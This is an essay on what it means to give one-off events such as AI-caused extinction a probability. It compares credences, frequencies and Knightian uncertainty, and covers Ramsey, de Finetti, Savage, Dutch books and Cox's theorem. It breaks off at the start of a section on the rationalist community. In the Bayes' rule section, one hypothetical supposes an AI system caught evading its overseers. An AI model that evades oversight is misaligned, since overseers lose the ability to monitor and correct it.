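# Degrees of belief, frequencies and Knightian uncertainty: why people disagree about giving one-off events a probability

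## What a probability for a one-off event could mean

The sentence "There is a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100" gives a probability to a one-off event, one that will happen once or not at all, with no series of similar trials behind it. Such numbers are common enough in the debate about AI to have a nickname, P(doom), meaning a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) lists around 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) notes that answers in a large survey of AI researchers ranged from 0% to 100%.

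Some of that spread comes from disagreement about AI. But people also disagree about what it means to give a one-off event a probability, and that dispute is older than AI. Three readings of the opening sentence are common.

### Three readings of one sentence

On the belief reading, the speaker is reporting a credence, which is a degree of belief in a proposition, written as a number from 0 to 1. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, said "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", which fits this reading well (quoted in Harford's *The problem with P(doom)*, 2026). *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) recommends giving such a number meaning by comparing it with coins or dice. A credence of 0.1 means that the speaker is about as confident of extinction as of drawing the one black ball from an urn of ten. If a colleague says 1%, the two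 have different opinions, and both may be reporting them accurately. The blogger Scott Alexander says in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that "this scientist has a probability of X" is the same type of statement as "this scientist believes X".

Frequentism is the view that a probability is the proportion of cases with some outcome in a long run of repeated trials, so "10%" has to mean one in ten of something. It can handle a forecast of rain tomorrow, which looks like a single event, by taking all the days for which the forecaster gave the same figure and counting how many had rain. Nobody has to imagine a large collection of tomorrows, some of them wet, as a data scientist remarks in *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023). With human extinction, there are no such cases to count, before or after. The mathematician Richard von Mises, a frequentist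 of the strictest kind, rejected even talk of a single person's probability of death. He wrote that the phrase "has no meaning at all for us", a remark discussed at length in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002).

People who take the remaining view understand the sentence and would welcome a number, but think none is available. The economist Frank Knight separated measurable risk from uncertainty for which no measurable probability is available, and *Dark Speculation* (2025) applies his idea to the most advanced AI systems. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of differences of opinion about AI risk, records a version of the idea in public argument, where two speakers reason that a valid probability needs earlier occurrences and known mechanisms, and that AI doom has neither. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, comes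 close to this position but still gives a number. In 2026 he told CNN 10% to 20%, and said in the same conversation that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

A fire insurer, by contrast, might say that a certain warehouse has a 10% chance of a serious fire within thirty years, based on records of 10,000 similar warehouses, 1,000 of which had such a fire over thirty years. Anyone who knows the records and nothing else about the building can sensibly hold a credence of 0.1. A frequentist can accept the number as a frequency, though a strict one will apply it only to the class of warehouses and not to this one. An economist will call it a risk in Knight's sense and work out a premium. The records are not perfect. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by two computer scientists, says that estimates for car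 accidents might vary by something like 20% with the choice of past data, but that this is good enough for insurance companies. So the insurer and the customer can do business without a theory of probability. The three readings no longer agree when there are no such records, as with the sentence about AI.

All of them also depend on which event the number is for, which is easy to overlook. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) gives the example of a forecast of a 40% chance of rain. This could mean that rain fell at some point on 40% of similar days in the past, or that rain will fall for about 40% of the day, in which case the chance of rain at some point is close to 100%. "Doom" is even less precise. Scribner notes that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over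 society. The sentence at the top of this section specifies extinction and a date, but it doesn't define "causes". Two people could therefore give different numbers only because one of them counts extinction from a pathogen that a terrorist designed using AI and the other does not.

### The arithmetic that everyone accepts

People who disagree about giving one-off events a probability accept the same mathematics. The standard axioms, which Andrey Kolmogorov set out in 1933, require that no probability is below 0 and that the whole set of possibilities has probability 1. They also require that if two outcomes cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. Someone who gives extinction by AI a probability of 10% must therefore give 90% to its not happening, and at least 10% to extinction from any cause. But the axioms barely constrain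 the starting numbers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, so one person can say 10% and another one in a million without either breaking them.

Conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption of another:

P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

A fair die has a probability of 1/6 of landing on 1. Given that it lands on an odd number, the probability is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. Rearranged, the same formula lets a forecaster calculate a probability from its parts. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI far more capable than people arrives by 2100, and a 20% chance that AI causes extinction in that century if such AI arrives. They also think no less capable AI could cause extinction. Their probability of extinction by AI in that century is then 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which commits them to the opening sentence.

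Bayes' rule says how a probability should change with evidence. It is simplest in odds, the probability for a hypothesis divided by the probability against it, so that 10% becomes odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The probability before the evidence is the prior. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. If an inspector finds faulty wiring in the warehouse, and the insurer's files show faulty wiring in 60% of warehouses that later burned and 20% of those that did not, the likelihood ratio is 3. Multiplying prior odds of 1 to 9 (a probability of 10%) by 3 gives odds of 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%. Counting gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 warehouses, 100 burn, and 60 of these had faulty wiring. Of the 900 that do not burn, 180 had it. So 60 of the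 240 warehouses with faulty wiring burn, which is 25%.

Suppose that a laboratory catches an AI system evading its overseers, and that someone with a credence of 0.1 in extinction thinks such evasion is three times as probable in a world heading for extinction as in one that is not. The arithmetic is the same as in the warehouse example and again gives 25%. But the prior and the ratio are now both somebody's judgement, whereas the 10%, 60% and 20% in the warehouse example all came from records.

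Expected value, the last of the shared tools, is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a fire would cost the insurer $500,000, a 10% chance of one has an expected cost of $50,000. The mathematician Timothy Gowers uses the same rule in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) to calculate that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, one thousandth of the world's population. This figure depends on the size of the reduction, so someone who puts the probability of extinction at 10% and someone who puts it at 2% get the same result if they agree on the reduction.

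These two sums differ, though, in whether anyone could observe the expected value. An insurer with 10,000 such policies can expect to pay out about 10,000 × $50,000, as long as the fires are independent of each other, so the average shows up in its accounts. Nobody will ever observe eight million people saved from extinction, because extinction either happens or it doesn't. Someone who uses expected value to guide a one-off choice therefore needs a reason for weighing outcomes by their probabilities that doesn't depend on a long run of similar choices.

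Bayes' rule and expected value both need actual numbers. This counts against the modest interpretation in *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, which treats Bayesian probabilities as a kind of ranking, in which only the order matters. The article discusses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the chance of extinction: 1 in 10 from "unaligned artificial intelligence", 1 in 1,000 from climate change and 1 in a million from an asteroid. Ord means these numbers loosely, as orders of magnitude, but people who state a P(doom) usually intend more than a ranking. If Ord's figure for AI were 1 in 500, the ranking would stay the same, but the case for spending money on the problem would be weaker.

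### Meaning, warrant and use

Arguments about P(doom) often go wrong because the two sides are answering different questions. One question is whether the number has a definite meaning. Another is whether there is any reason to say 10% rather than 1% or 40%. A third is whether a government should act on it. In 1966 the philosopher Wesley Salmon drew up a similar list for theories of probability in general. He wanted a theory to make the axioms of probability true, to allow some way of finding the values, at least in principle, and to explain how probability can be a guide to life.

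The questions are separate because people can agree about what a probability for a one-off event means but disagree about whether a particular one is justified. The computer scientists' essay is among the most forceful attacks on P(doom), and Alexander's is a spirited defence of probabilities for one-off events, yet the critics "largely agree" with him that there is nothing wrong in principle with giving a unique event a probability. They object that the probabilities given for extinction by AI aren't justified. A forecaster, they argue, can persuade a sceptic by pointing to past cases, reasoning from a theory or showing a record of good judgement, and for extinction by AI they find no suitable past cases, reliable theory or relevant record. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* illustrates the point about records with a forecaster who gives a ceasefire a 17% chance. The number is useful because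 the same person has said 17% about hundreds of other things and roughly 17% of them happened, but nobody has a record like that for events without precedent.

Alexander replies that a probability was never supposed to show how much the speaker knows. The chance of heads is 50% for a fair coin, for a coin you suspect is biased without knowing to which side, and for an unknown process whose two outcomes a stranger has labelled "heads" and "tails". The state of knowledge is quite different in each case, but the number is the same. Anyone who wants to know what the number is based on can ask. This seems right as an account of meaning, but it doesn't answer the critics' objection, because they did ask and were not satisfied with the answers.

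Some one-off events may have a warranted probability. No asteroid has ended the human species, and one could do so only once. Still, the scientist Jean-Marc Salotti used the history of impacts on the Moon to help estimate the chance of an extinction-level impact in the next century at about 1 in 300 million. Ord's figure for the same danger is about 300 times higher, but both can say what would change their estimates. That is much harder to do for estimates of the danger from AI.

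Using such probabilities raises separate problems, and these now matter in practice. In September 2026, after two Anthropic researchers had warned publicly that AI could lead to human extinction, growing numbers of American lawmakers called for new rules, according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026). The two computer scientists argue in their essay that a government that restricts people's freedom has to justify itself to those affected, and that a guess, however sincere, cannot do that. A reader objected beneath the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either. This objection counts against the essay's stronger claim, that restricting AI development would probably make matters worse.

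A government may also act without estimating a probability. The European Union's AI Act defines risk by the probability of a harm together with its severity. Gasiola and colleagues point out that if a harm has never yet occurred, a company that equates probability with the frequency in its own data can report a probability of 0, and has a reason to collect as little data as possible. A Bayesian would start from a prior above 0, and a careful statistician would report an upper bound as well as the zero. On Gasiola and colleagues' reading, the Act mostly puts severity first, and it prohibits some practices because the harm would be so grave, whatever its probability. One example is live facial recognition by the police in public places, which is banned with a few exceptions.

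Conversely, a good number may be of little use. Harford tells of a maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power. The forecast might have been perfectly accurate, but the company needed to know whether that power would be in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles.

### Who tends to read the sentence which way

Three groups take part in this debate. Much of AI safety grew out of the rationalist community, a network of writers and readers around the website LessWrong and related blogs. Its members mostly treat probabilities as credences, or degrees of belief, and state them freely. Academics trained in statistics and machine learning often learned to treat probability as a long-run frequency, and many distrust a number that is not based on data. Economists draw on Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty, and are more likely to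 ask whether the probability can be known at all.

These tendencies have many exceptions. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both leading machine-learning researchers, give numbers, and Alexander cites Bengio's 20% for a global catastrophe. The computer scientists who reject P(doom) as a basis for policy do not object to one-off probabilities as such. One of the sharper attacks on these estimates, *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities*, appeared on LessWrong itself. It argues that without past events to decide between rival models, the evidence never outweighs the prior, so the estimate reflects the forecaster's choice of model rather than the world.

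## Probability as degree of belief

On the belief reading, a probability is a person's degree of confidence in something, so the result of an election, the guilt of a defendant and the extinction of humanity can all have one without a series of trials. But confidence seems to be a private feeling, and it isn't clear what would make a feeling 0.1 rather than 0.2, or why feelings should obey Kolmogorov's axioms. Three people worked out an answer by measuring a belief by the choices it leads to: the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey in "Truth and Probability" (1926), the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti in *La prévision* (1937) and the American statistician Leonard Savage in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Their work is the origin of subjective Bayesianism, the view that probabilities are credences, bound by the probability axioms and revised by Bayes' rule.

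### Measuring a belief by a choice

Ramsey gives an example of measuring degree of belief without money. A traveller at a crossroads thinks that one road is probably right, and sees somebody across the fields who would know. Suppose the traveller would lose an hour by taking the wrong road, and would go up to 15 minutes out of the way to ask, but no further. At that limit, the traveller considers a certain loss of 15 minutes as bad as the chance of losing 60. The traveller's credence that the road is wrong is therefore 15/60, or 0.25, and the credence that it is right is 0.75. This method gives a probability for a single choice without requiring anyone to know how often other travellers have gone wrong there.

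This calculation takes for granted that losing an hour is exactly four times as bad as losing 15 minutes. To avoid such assumptions, Ramsey looked for a proposition whose truth doesn't matter to the person for its own sake, such as whether a stranger's coin lands heads. He called it "ethically neutral". Suppose someone would rather have a holiday than a book, but doesn't care whether the holiday comes with heads and the book with tails or the other way round. That person's credence in heads must be one half. An even gamble of this kind gives a scale of value, because anything the person likes exactly as much as the gamble lies halfway between the book and the holiday. With values on a scale, Ramsey could define a credence in any proposition p. If someone is indifferent between getting X for certain and getting Y if p is true and Z if p is false, then:

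credence in p = (value of X − value of Z) / (value of Y − value of Z)

Ramsey only sketched the proof that this works, and philosophers are still improving on it. In *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, Elliott offers a new theorem of the same kind that doesn't need the neutral proposition.

De Finetti developed his theory without knowing of Ramsey's, starting from a distrust of frequencies. Flaminio, Godo and Hosni explain in *On the logical structure of de Finetti's notion of event* (2014) that he thought the standard mathematics gave no general reason to apply probability to single events. He also doubted that events repeat, since nobody knows all the conditions of an experiment. On this view, each toss of a coin is a one-off event, and people group it with other tosses because they see no difference that matters. In *On the Probability Concept* (1933), he remarked that everybody makes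 conjectures in daily life and acts on their probability, and he gave a budget as an example.

His way of measuring a credence, now the usual one, uses a ticket that pays $1 if a proposition is true and nothing if it is false. A person's credence is the price, in dollars, at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket. Someone whose price for a ticket on rain tomorrow is 30 cents has a credence of 0.3 that it will rain.

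### The Dutch book

So far, nothing prevents someone from having a credence of 0.6 that a bill will pass and also 0.6 that it won't. By the definition, this person would accept a price of 60 cents for a ticket on either outcome, so a bookmaker can sell this person both tickets.

| | The bill passes | The bill fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on "passes", bought for 60 cents | gain of 40 cents | loss of 60 cents |
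| Ticket on "fails", bought for 60 cents | loss of 60 cents | gain of 40 cents |
| Both together | loss of 20 cents | loss of 20 cents |

The buyer has paid $1.20 for two tickets that will pay $1 in total, so the buyer loses 20 cents whatever happens to the bill. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. The bookmaker can make these bets without knowing anything about the bill. If both credences were 0.4, the bookmaker would buy the two tickets from the same person for 80 cents and collect $1, so that person would again lose 20 cents.

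Someone who violates the axiom about adding probabilities is also open to a Dutch book. Suppose their credences are 0.3 that Smith wins an election, 0.2 that Jones does, and 0.4 that one or the other does. They buy a one-dollar ticket on each candidate, for 50 cents in total, and sell a one-dollar ticket on "Smith or Jones" for 40 cents. If either candidate wins, they collect a dollar and pay out a dollar. If neither wins, no ticket pays, so they lose 10 cents in every case.

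By the Dutch book theorem, if betting prices break the probability axioms, some set of bets at those prices will lose money whatever happens. De Finetti called prices coherent if they allow no such losses, and the theorem and its converse imply that prices are coherent exactly when they obey the axioms. The converse is essential because a bad result of breaking the axioms is a reason to obey them only if obeying them avoids it. As Hájek observes in *Dutch Book Arguments*, everybody who breaks the axioms will die one day, but so will everybody who obeys them. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, showing that if prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices is certain to lose. Each bet then has an expected value of zero, so any finite combination of them does too, whereas a combination that lost in every case would have an expected value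 below zero.

However, the person with two credences of 0.6 would also sell both tickets, collecting $1.20 and paying out $1. Hájek calls this a "Czech book", and it seems to be as good a reason for breaking the axioms as the Dutch book is for obeying them. His solution is to let people accept bets they consider better than fair as well as bets they consider exactly fair. Someone with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 will then buy both tickets at 40 cents each and make a certain 20 cents. People who obey the axioms can therefore make sure gains too, but only those who break them are exposed to sure losses.

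Betting arguments can also support Bayes' rule for revising beliefs. De Finetti used a conditional ticket, which pays $1 if A and B are both true, pays nothing if B is true and A is false, and is refunded if B is false. Its price in dollars is the buyer's credence in A given B. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 in B and 0.6 in A given B, but will lower their credence in A to 0.4 on learning B. A bookmaker sells them the conditional ticket for 60 cents and, for 10 cents, a second ticket that pays 20 cents if B is true. If B is false, they get the 60 cents back but lose the 10 cents. If B is true, the bookmaker buys back the conditional ticket for 40 cents, so they lose 20 cents on it and gain 10 on the second ticket, which is again a net loss of 10 cents.

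David Lewis proved the general version, but Hájek reports that fewer philosophers accept its conclusion than accept the conclusion about credences held at one time. The philosopher David Christensen compares the person before and after learning B to a husband and wife with different opinions. A bookmaker could make money from the couple's combined bets even if neither of them is irrational. The comparison seems too generous to someone who plans in advance to abandon their conditional credences, but it is more convincing when someone has simply reconsidered.

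### Savage's theorem

By using prices, de Finetti assumed that a second dollar is worth as much as the first. Savage assumed nothing about money and started from preferences alone. In his scheme, a state is a way the world might turn out, a consequence is anything that might happen to the person, and an act assigns a consequence to each state. Carrying an umbrella, for example, means staying dry if it rains and carrying a useless object if it doesn't. The person ranks every possible act, and Savage set seven conditions on the ranking.

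Savage's most famous axiom is the sure-thing principle. He described a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and wonders whether the next presidential election matters. The businessman would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy. More exactly, if two acts have the same consequence in some state of the world, that state should not affect the choice between them. Suppose one act pays $100 if Smith wins, another pays $100 if Jones wins, and both pay the same sum if anyone else does. Whether that sum is $0 or $100 should not affect which act the person prefers. Daniel Ellsberg later pointed out that many people's choices violate this principle when they don't know the probabilities.

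Preferences between acts also reveal which events a person thinks more probable. Someone who would rather receive a prize if A happens than if B happens regards A as more probable, and another of Savage's conditions is that changing the prize shouldn't reverse the preference. To get from this ranking to numbers, he required that the person can divide the world into events as improbable as anyone likes, for example by the outcomes of a long run of coin tosses. If someone would rather receive a prize if A happens than if four tosses in a row land heads, but would rather receive it if three in a row land heads than if A happens, their credence in A is between 1/16 and 1/8. Longer runs narrow the range until only one number fits.

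Savage proved that if a person's preferences meet all seven conditions, that person ranks acts as if they had a probability for every event and a utility, or numerical value, for every consequence, and always preferred the act with the higher expected utility. Only one set of probabilities fits the ranking, and the utilities are fixed except for the choice of a zero and a unit, as with temperature. Consistency between preferences is therefore a reason to weigh outcomes by their probabilities even in a choice that happens only once, whereas the insurer's arithmetic relied on an average over many cases.

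### Cox and Jaynes: probability without bets

The physicist Richard Cox reached the same axioms in 1946 without mentioning bets or preferences. Edwin Jaynes, also a physicist, built *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* (2003) on Cox's result. Jaynes required that degrees of plausibility be real numbers, that they rise and fall in line with common sense, and that reasoning be consistent, so that two correct ways of working something out give the same answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, adopted the approach from Jaynes. *The Next Swan*, an essay on LessWrong, contrasts this approach and its three requirements with Ramsey's account based on betting.

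Consistency does most of the work. Suppose some rule F gives the plausibility of "A and B" from the plausibility of A and the plausibility of B given A. To find the plausibility of A, B and C together, a reasoner can combine A with B and then bring in C, or combine B with C and then bring in A. The answers have to agree, so that:

F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z))

Taking averages fails this test. The average of 0.2 and 0.4 is 0.3, and averaging that with 0.8 gives 0.55, but averaging 0.4 and 0.8 first gives 0.6, and averaging that with 0.2 gives 0.4. Multiplication passes, and Cox proved that, under some smoothness conditions, every rule that passes is equivalent to multiplication once the numbers are suitably rescaled. A similar argument shows that the probabilities of A and not-A must sum to 1. People may state plausibility as odds or as points out of a hundred, but if they reason consistently,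 their numbers can be converted into probabilities.

In 1999 the computer scientist Joseph Halpern constructed a small, finite set of propositions for which Cox's conclusion fails, so the theorem needs a rich enough set of propositions with intermediate plausibilities. For one-off events, the requirement that plausibility be a real number matters more. Any two real numbers are either equal or one is larger, so this requirement assumes that every pair of propositions can be compared. John Maynard Keynes had denied that in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). Someone who can't say which is more probable, extinction by AI or drawing the one black ball from an urn of ten, and can't say that they are equally probable either, can reject Cox's argument at its first step.

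### Must a rational person have a price for everything?

De Finetti's definition assumes that a person would buy and sell a ticket at the same price. Suppose a cautious person will pay no more than 5 cents for a ticket on some event, and won't sell one for less than 20. If they will also pay up to 80 cents for the opposite ticket and won't sell it for less than 95, no bookmaker can guarantee a profit from them. A person can therefore avoid a sure loss without settling on one exact number. Philosophers say such a person has an imprecise credence, a state of belief represented by a set of probabilities instead of one.

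People can also refuse to bet. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter replied in 1976 that incoherent prices would be irrational if people were forced to bet, so they are irrational even when people are free to refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* rejects this, partly because someone forced to bet can sensibly post a price that differs from their degree of belief. Suppose someone knows that a statement is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, but not which. Any price between 0 and 1 exposes them to a sure loss, so they may do better to guess 0 or 1, even though their actual confidence is 0.5.

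Ramsey had a better reply. He thought people are betting all their lives, since anyone who goes to the station is betting that a train will run. Similarly, a government that leaves AI alone is making a choice under uncertainty, as is one that restricts it. Ramsey is right that people make such bets, but this doesn't establish that they have exact credences. Going to the station shows only that someone's confidence that a train will run is above some threshold, which may be low if the station is next door.

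Even a person who trades tickets may not trade them at prices that match their credences. Hájek mentions somebody who needs $1 for the bus home and will gamble at terrible odds to get it. He also describes a man who is confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood, but knows that she hates him betting on politics. Betting on Labour would make him less confident about her mood. The Dutch book for addition assumes that several bets together are worth the sum of their separate values, and cases like this threaten that assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a person with $4 who needs $2 for the fare. Either of two $2 bets may be acceptable, but taking both would mean walking home.

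The standard remedy is to state the prizes in utility instead of money. But people usually define utility through a theorem like Ramsey's or Savage's, which already yields coherent credences, so the betting argument is unnecessary.

More subtly, the definition may assume part of what the argument is meant to prove. The philosopher Brian Hedden noticed that the usual calculation of a fair price weights "not A" by 1 minus the credence in A. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in both A and "not A" could instead use their actual credences. For a ticket bought at 60 cents, they would then weight both the possible gain of 40 cents and the possible loss of 60 cents by 0.6. The total is minus 12 cents, so they would turn the ticket down.

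### A fault in belief or in betting?

Even if these problems could be fixed, the Dutch book would show only that incoherence is bad for one's finances, and it isn't obvious why that should make it a bad way to think. Christensen imagined a Bayesian Thought Police that tortures anyone who violates the axioms. Obeying would be prudent, but the threat would not be evidence that the axioms are correct. His *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism* (2001) extends the complaint to theorems like Savage's, because they also depend on a link between beliefs and preferences.

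Ramsey seems to have thought the point was the inconsistency rather than the lost money. He wrote that an incoherent person's choices would depend on how someone described the options, "which would be absurd", and mentioned the cunning bettor only afterwards. In the example of the bill, the two tickets together amount to a dollar, but the person values them at $1.20 as two tickets and at $1 as a dollar note. The philosophers Brian Skyrms and Brad Armendt defend this reading, on which the sure loss only illustrates an inconsistency that exists whether or not anybody offers a bet.

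This argument is much better, but it doesn't cover every case. Someone who has never heard that Fermat's last theorem has been proved, and gives it a probability of 0.9, breaks the axioms if these require certainty about every mathematical truth. But they may not be valuing one thing in two ways, and 0.9 may be a sensible response to what they know. The usual answer is that coherence is an ideal for reasoners with unlimited logical ability. People can approach it in simple cases, such as the probabilities that a bill will pass and that it will fail, but not in general.

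Christensen wanted to show that the fault lies in the beliefs themselves. In *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* (1996), he suggested that credences "sanction" certain bets as fair, whether or not the person wants to make them, and that those that sanction a guaranteed loss are defective. He later restricted the argument to imaginary people who care only about money and value every dollar equally, then extended the conclusion to everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that even for these people, the sure loss comes from their beliefs and their desire for money together, so it can't be blamed on the beliefs alone.

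An argument from accuracy avoids the problem by leaving out desires for money. Suppose the penalty for a credence is the square of its distance from the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Someone with a credence of 0.6 that the bill will pass and 0.6 that it will fail gets a total penalty of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether or not it passes. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would get a total of 0.5 either way, so this incoherent person could have been closer to the truth whatever happened. De Finetti knew the mathematics, and James Joyce made it into an argument about belief in 1998. The result depends on the choice of penalty. If the penalty is the distance itself, both pairs total 1 and the advantage disappears. Defenders of the argument therefore have to justify squares, or something like them, as the measure of inaccuracy, but this is at least a question about belief.

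### Having credences, or behaving as if one had them

Savage showed that someone who satisfies his conditions chooses as if they were maximising expected utility, but other descriptions fit the same choices. In a 2000 example, Lyle Zynda replaced every probability p with 9p + 1, so that the numbers run from 1 to 10, and adjusted the rule for combining them with values to compensate. The new description predicts the same preferences, though its numbers break the axioms of probability. Savage's probabilities are unique only if the person is maximising expected utility, and no list of choices can establish that.

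One can also imagine beliefs without preferences. In 2007, Lina Eriksson and Hájek described a Zen monk who has become indifferent to everything. The monk may still think rain is more probable than snow, but has no betting prices.

In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a note written in 1929, Ramsey stopped treating his theory of degrees of belief as psychology and instead treated it as a condition of consistency on people who act to maximise expected utility. According to *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, readers have often taken de Finetti to be a behaviourist, for whom a degree of belief is simply a disposition to bet.

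On Ramsey's final reading, it matters less whether someone had a 10% credence in extinction before being asked. People who say 10% may well have made up the number on the spot. If they go on to use it, the theory determines what else they must accept, but it gives them no reason to think the number was already in their heads.

### Betting on extinction

A ticket that pays $1 if AI causes human extinction by 2100 is worth nothing to anybody, because if it wins, no one will be left to pay or collect. Someone who is 90% confident of extinction and someone who is 1% confident should both be willing to sell it for a cent. Leaving aside the long wait for the money, both should value the opposite ticket at the full $1. The two prices add up to $1, as they should, so no Dutch book is possible. But they are the same for everybody, so they give no information about anyone's credence.

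One way round this is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030. If a dollar is worth the same at either date, the deal breaks even for Yudkowsky at a credence of 0.5. But doubling over 13 years is an interest rate of about 5.5% a year above inflation, and an ordinary loan wouldn't be repaid after the end of the world either. Anyone who can borrow more cheaply has no reason to take the bet, however pessimistic they are, and anyone with expensive credit-card debt might take it without worrying about AI. Pessimists should want to spend more before 2030 and less afterwards, which would affect how much they save, but saving also depends on age, income and patience.

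More generally, the value of a prize may depend on the event that decides who wins it, a difficulty economists call state-dependent utility. Robert Aumann raised it in a letter to Savage in 1971. In his example, a man's wife is about to have a dangerous operation. He thinks her chances are no better than even, but he would rather bet $100 on her survival than on a coin toss, because the money would mean little to him without her. Anyone who inferred his credence from the bet would overestimate how likely he thinks she is to survive.

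The same thing happens with a catastrophe that leaves survivors. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.1 in the collapse of civilisation and expects a dollar to be worth half as much to them afterwards. A ticket that pays a dollar if civilisation collapses is worth 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 to them. A dollar for certain is worth 0.05 + 0.9 = 0.95, so the most they would pay for the ticket is 0.05/0.95 of a dollar, or about 5.3 cents. Someone with a credence of 0.053, for whom a dollar always has the same value, would pay the same. The two would bet alike on collapse at any stake, as long as the first person still valued money half as much after a collapse. Savage's probabilities are unique only because his theory represents each consequence as having the same value in every state.

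Savage replied to Aumann that a consequence should include everything the man cares about, and said he could imagine the wife dying medically and yet being restored to her husband in good health. Savage's theory needs such imaginary cases because it requires a person to rank every possible assignment of consequences to states. For extinction, that includes acts that give someone a pleasant retirement in a world where everybody is dead. It's hard to see what such a preference would be evidence of.

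Other choices can be weak evidence of a person's credence. People who fear extinction may give money to prevent it, but the amount depends on how much they think is at stake as well as on their credence. Someone with a credence of 0.01 who values survival ten times as much as someone with a credence of 0.1 should pay the same amount to halve the danger, other things being equal.

The better reply is to stop using bets to measure degrees of belief. The comparison with drawing a black ball from an urn involves no prize, so it gives the number a meaning that no bet on extinction could. The reason for keeping such credences coherent then has to come from accuracy or from Cox's kind of consistency, instead of from the Dutch book argument. Believers in P(doom) also lose the discipline of the market, because nobody who overstates or understates the danger will ever lose a bet on extinction.

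### What coherence leaves open

Coherence is a relation between credences, so it puts almost no constraint on any single one. Philip Dawid and Maria Carla Galavotti observe that de Finetti's slogan, "probability does not exist", has encouraged the suspicion, shared by some physicists and forensic scientists, that subjectivism lets people assign any probability they like.

De Finetti did explain how evidence constrains opinion. Suppose someone looking at records of warehouse fires thinks that only the number of warehouses that burned matters, not the order of the cases. De Finetti called such cases exchangeable, and proved that anyone who views an unending series this way must reason as if there were an unknown underlying rate of fire. If they start by treating every rate as equally probable and then learn that 1,000 of 10,000 warehouses burned, their credence that the next one will burn is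 1,001/10,002, almost exactly 10%. Most other starting points would give nearly the same answer, because long records tend to bring opinions together. Before seeing any records, the same person would have a credence of one half, which comes entirely from their prior.

Many people have hoped to fix the prior by the principle of indifference, under which someone with no reason to favour any of several possibilities gives them equal probability. This works well for a die, where the six faces are the obvious possibilities. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen showed how it goes wrong with the example of a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres. If nothing else is known about the cubes, what is the probability that the next one has a side of 1 centimetre or less?

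If all side lengths up to 2 centimetres are equally probable, the probability that a cube's side is at most 1 centimetre is 1/2. The same cubes have face areas of up to 4 square centimetres, and a cube with a side of 1 centimetre has a face area of 1 square centimetre, so treating all areas as equally probable gives 1/4. The volumes go up to 8 cubic centimetres, and treating all volumes as equally probable gives 1/8. The same question gets three different answers, and ignorance about the cubes provides no reason to prefer length to area or volume.

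Jaynes thought that such problems could often be solved by asking which changes of description should not affect the answer. For the cubes, this suggests giving equal probability to equal ratios, so that a side between 0.5 and 1 centimetre is as probable as one between 1 and 2. The rule gives the same results for lengths, areas and volumes. But the range between 2 centimetres and zero contains infinitely many such halvings, and they can't all have the same positive probability. The calculation therefore needs a smallest possible cube, and choosing one requires some knowledge of the factory. The probability of a side of 1 centimetre or less is 1/2 if the smallest side is 0.5 centimetres, and about 0.85 if it is 0.02 centimetres.

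The problem is at least as bad with AI. If the two possibilities are that AI causes extinction and that it doesn't, the principle of indifference gives extinction a probability of 1/2. If there are three possibilities, that nobody builds AI far more capable than people, that somebody does and humanity survives, and that somebody does and humanity dies out, the probability of extinction is 1/3. Dividing survival into more possibilities lowers the probability of extinction as far as anyone likes, and dividing extinction by its causes raises it again. Few people would defend any of these numbers, but the principle doesn't determine which list of possibilities is right.

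De Finetti did not need the principle, because he never thought that ignorance determined a probability. In his view, people start with the opinions they have. Suppose one person starts at 10% and another at one in a million, and both see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. The first moves to 25% and the second only to about three in a million, and neither has made a mistake by the standard of coherence.

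## How the rationalist community came to put numbers on beliefs

If two people with the same information had priors of 10% and one in a million, de Finetti would have accepted both, but Jaynes would not. As Yudkowsky explains in *Probability is Subjectively Objective* (2008), Jaynes placed probability in the mind but denied that people could therefore make up their priors. He thought there was only one correct prior for each state of information.

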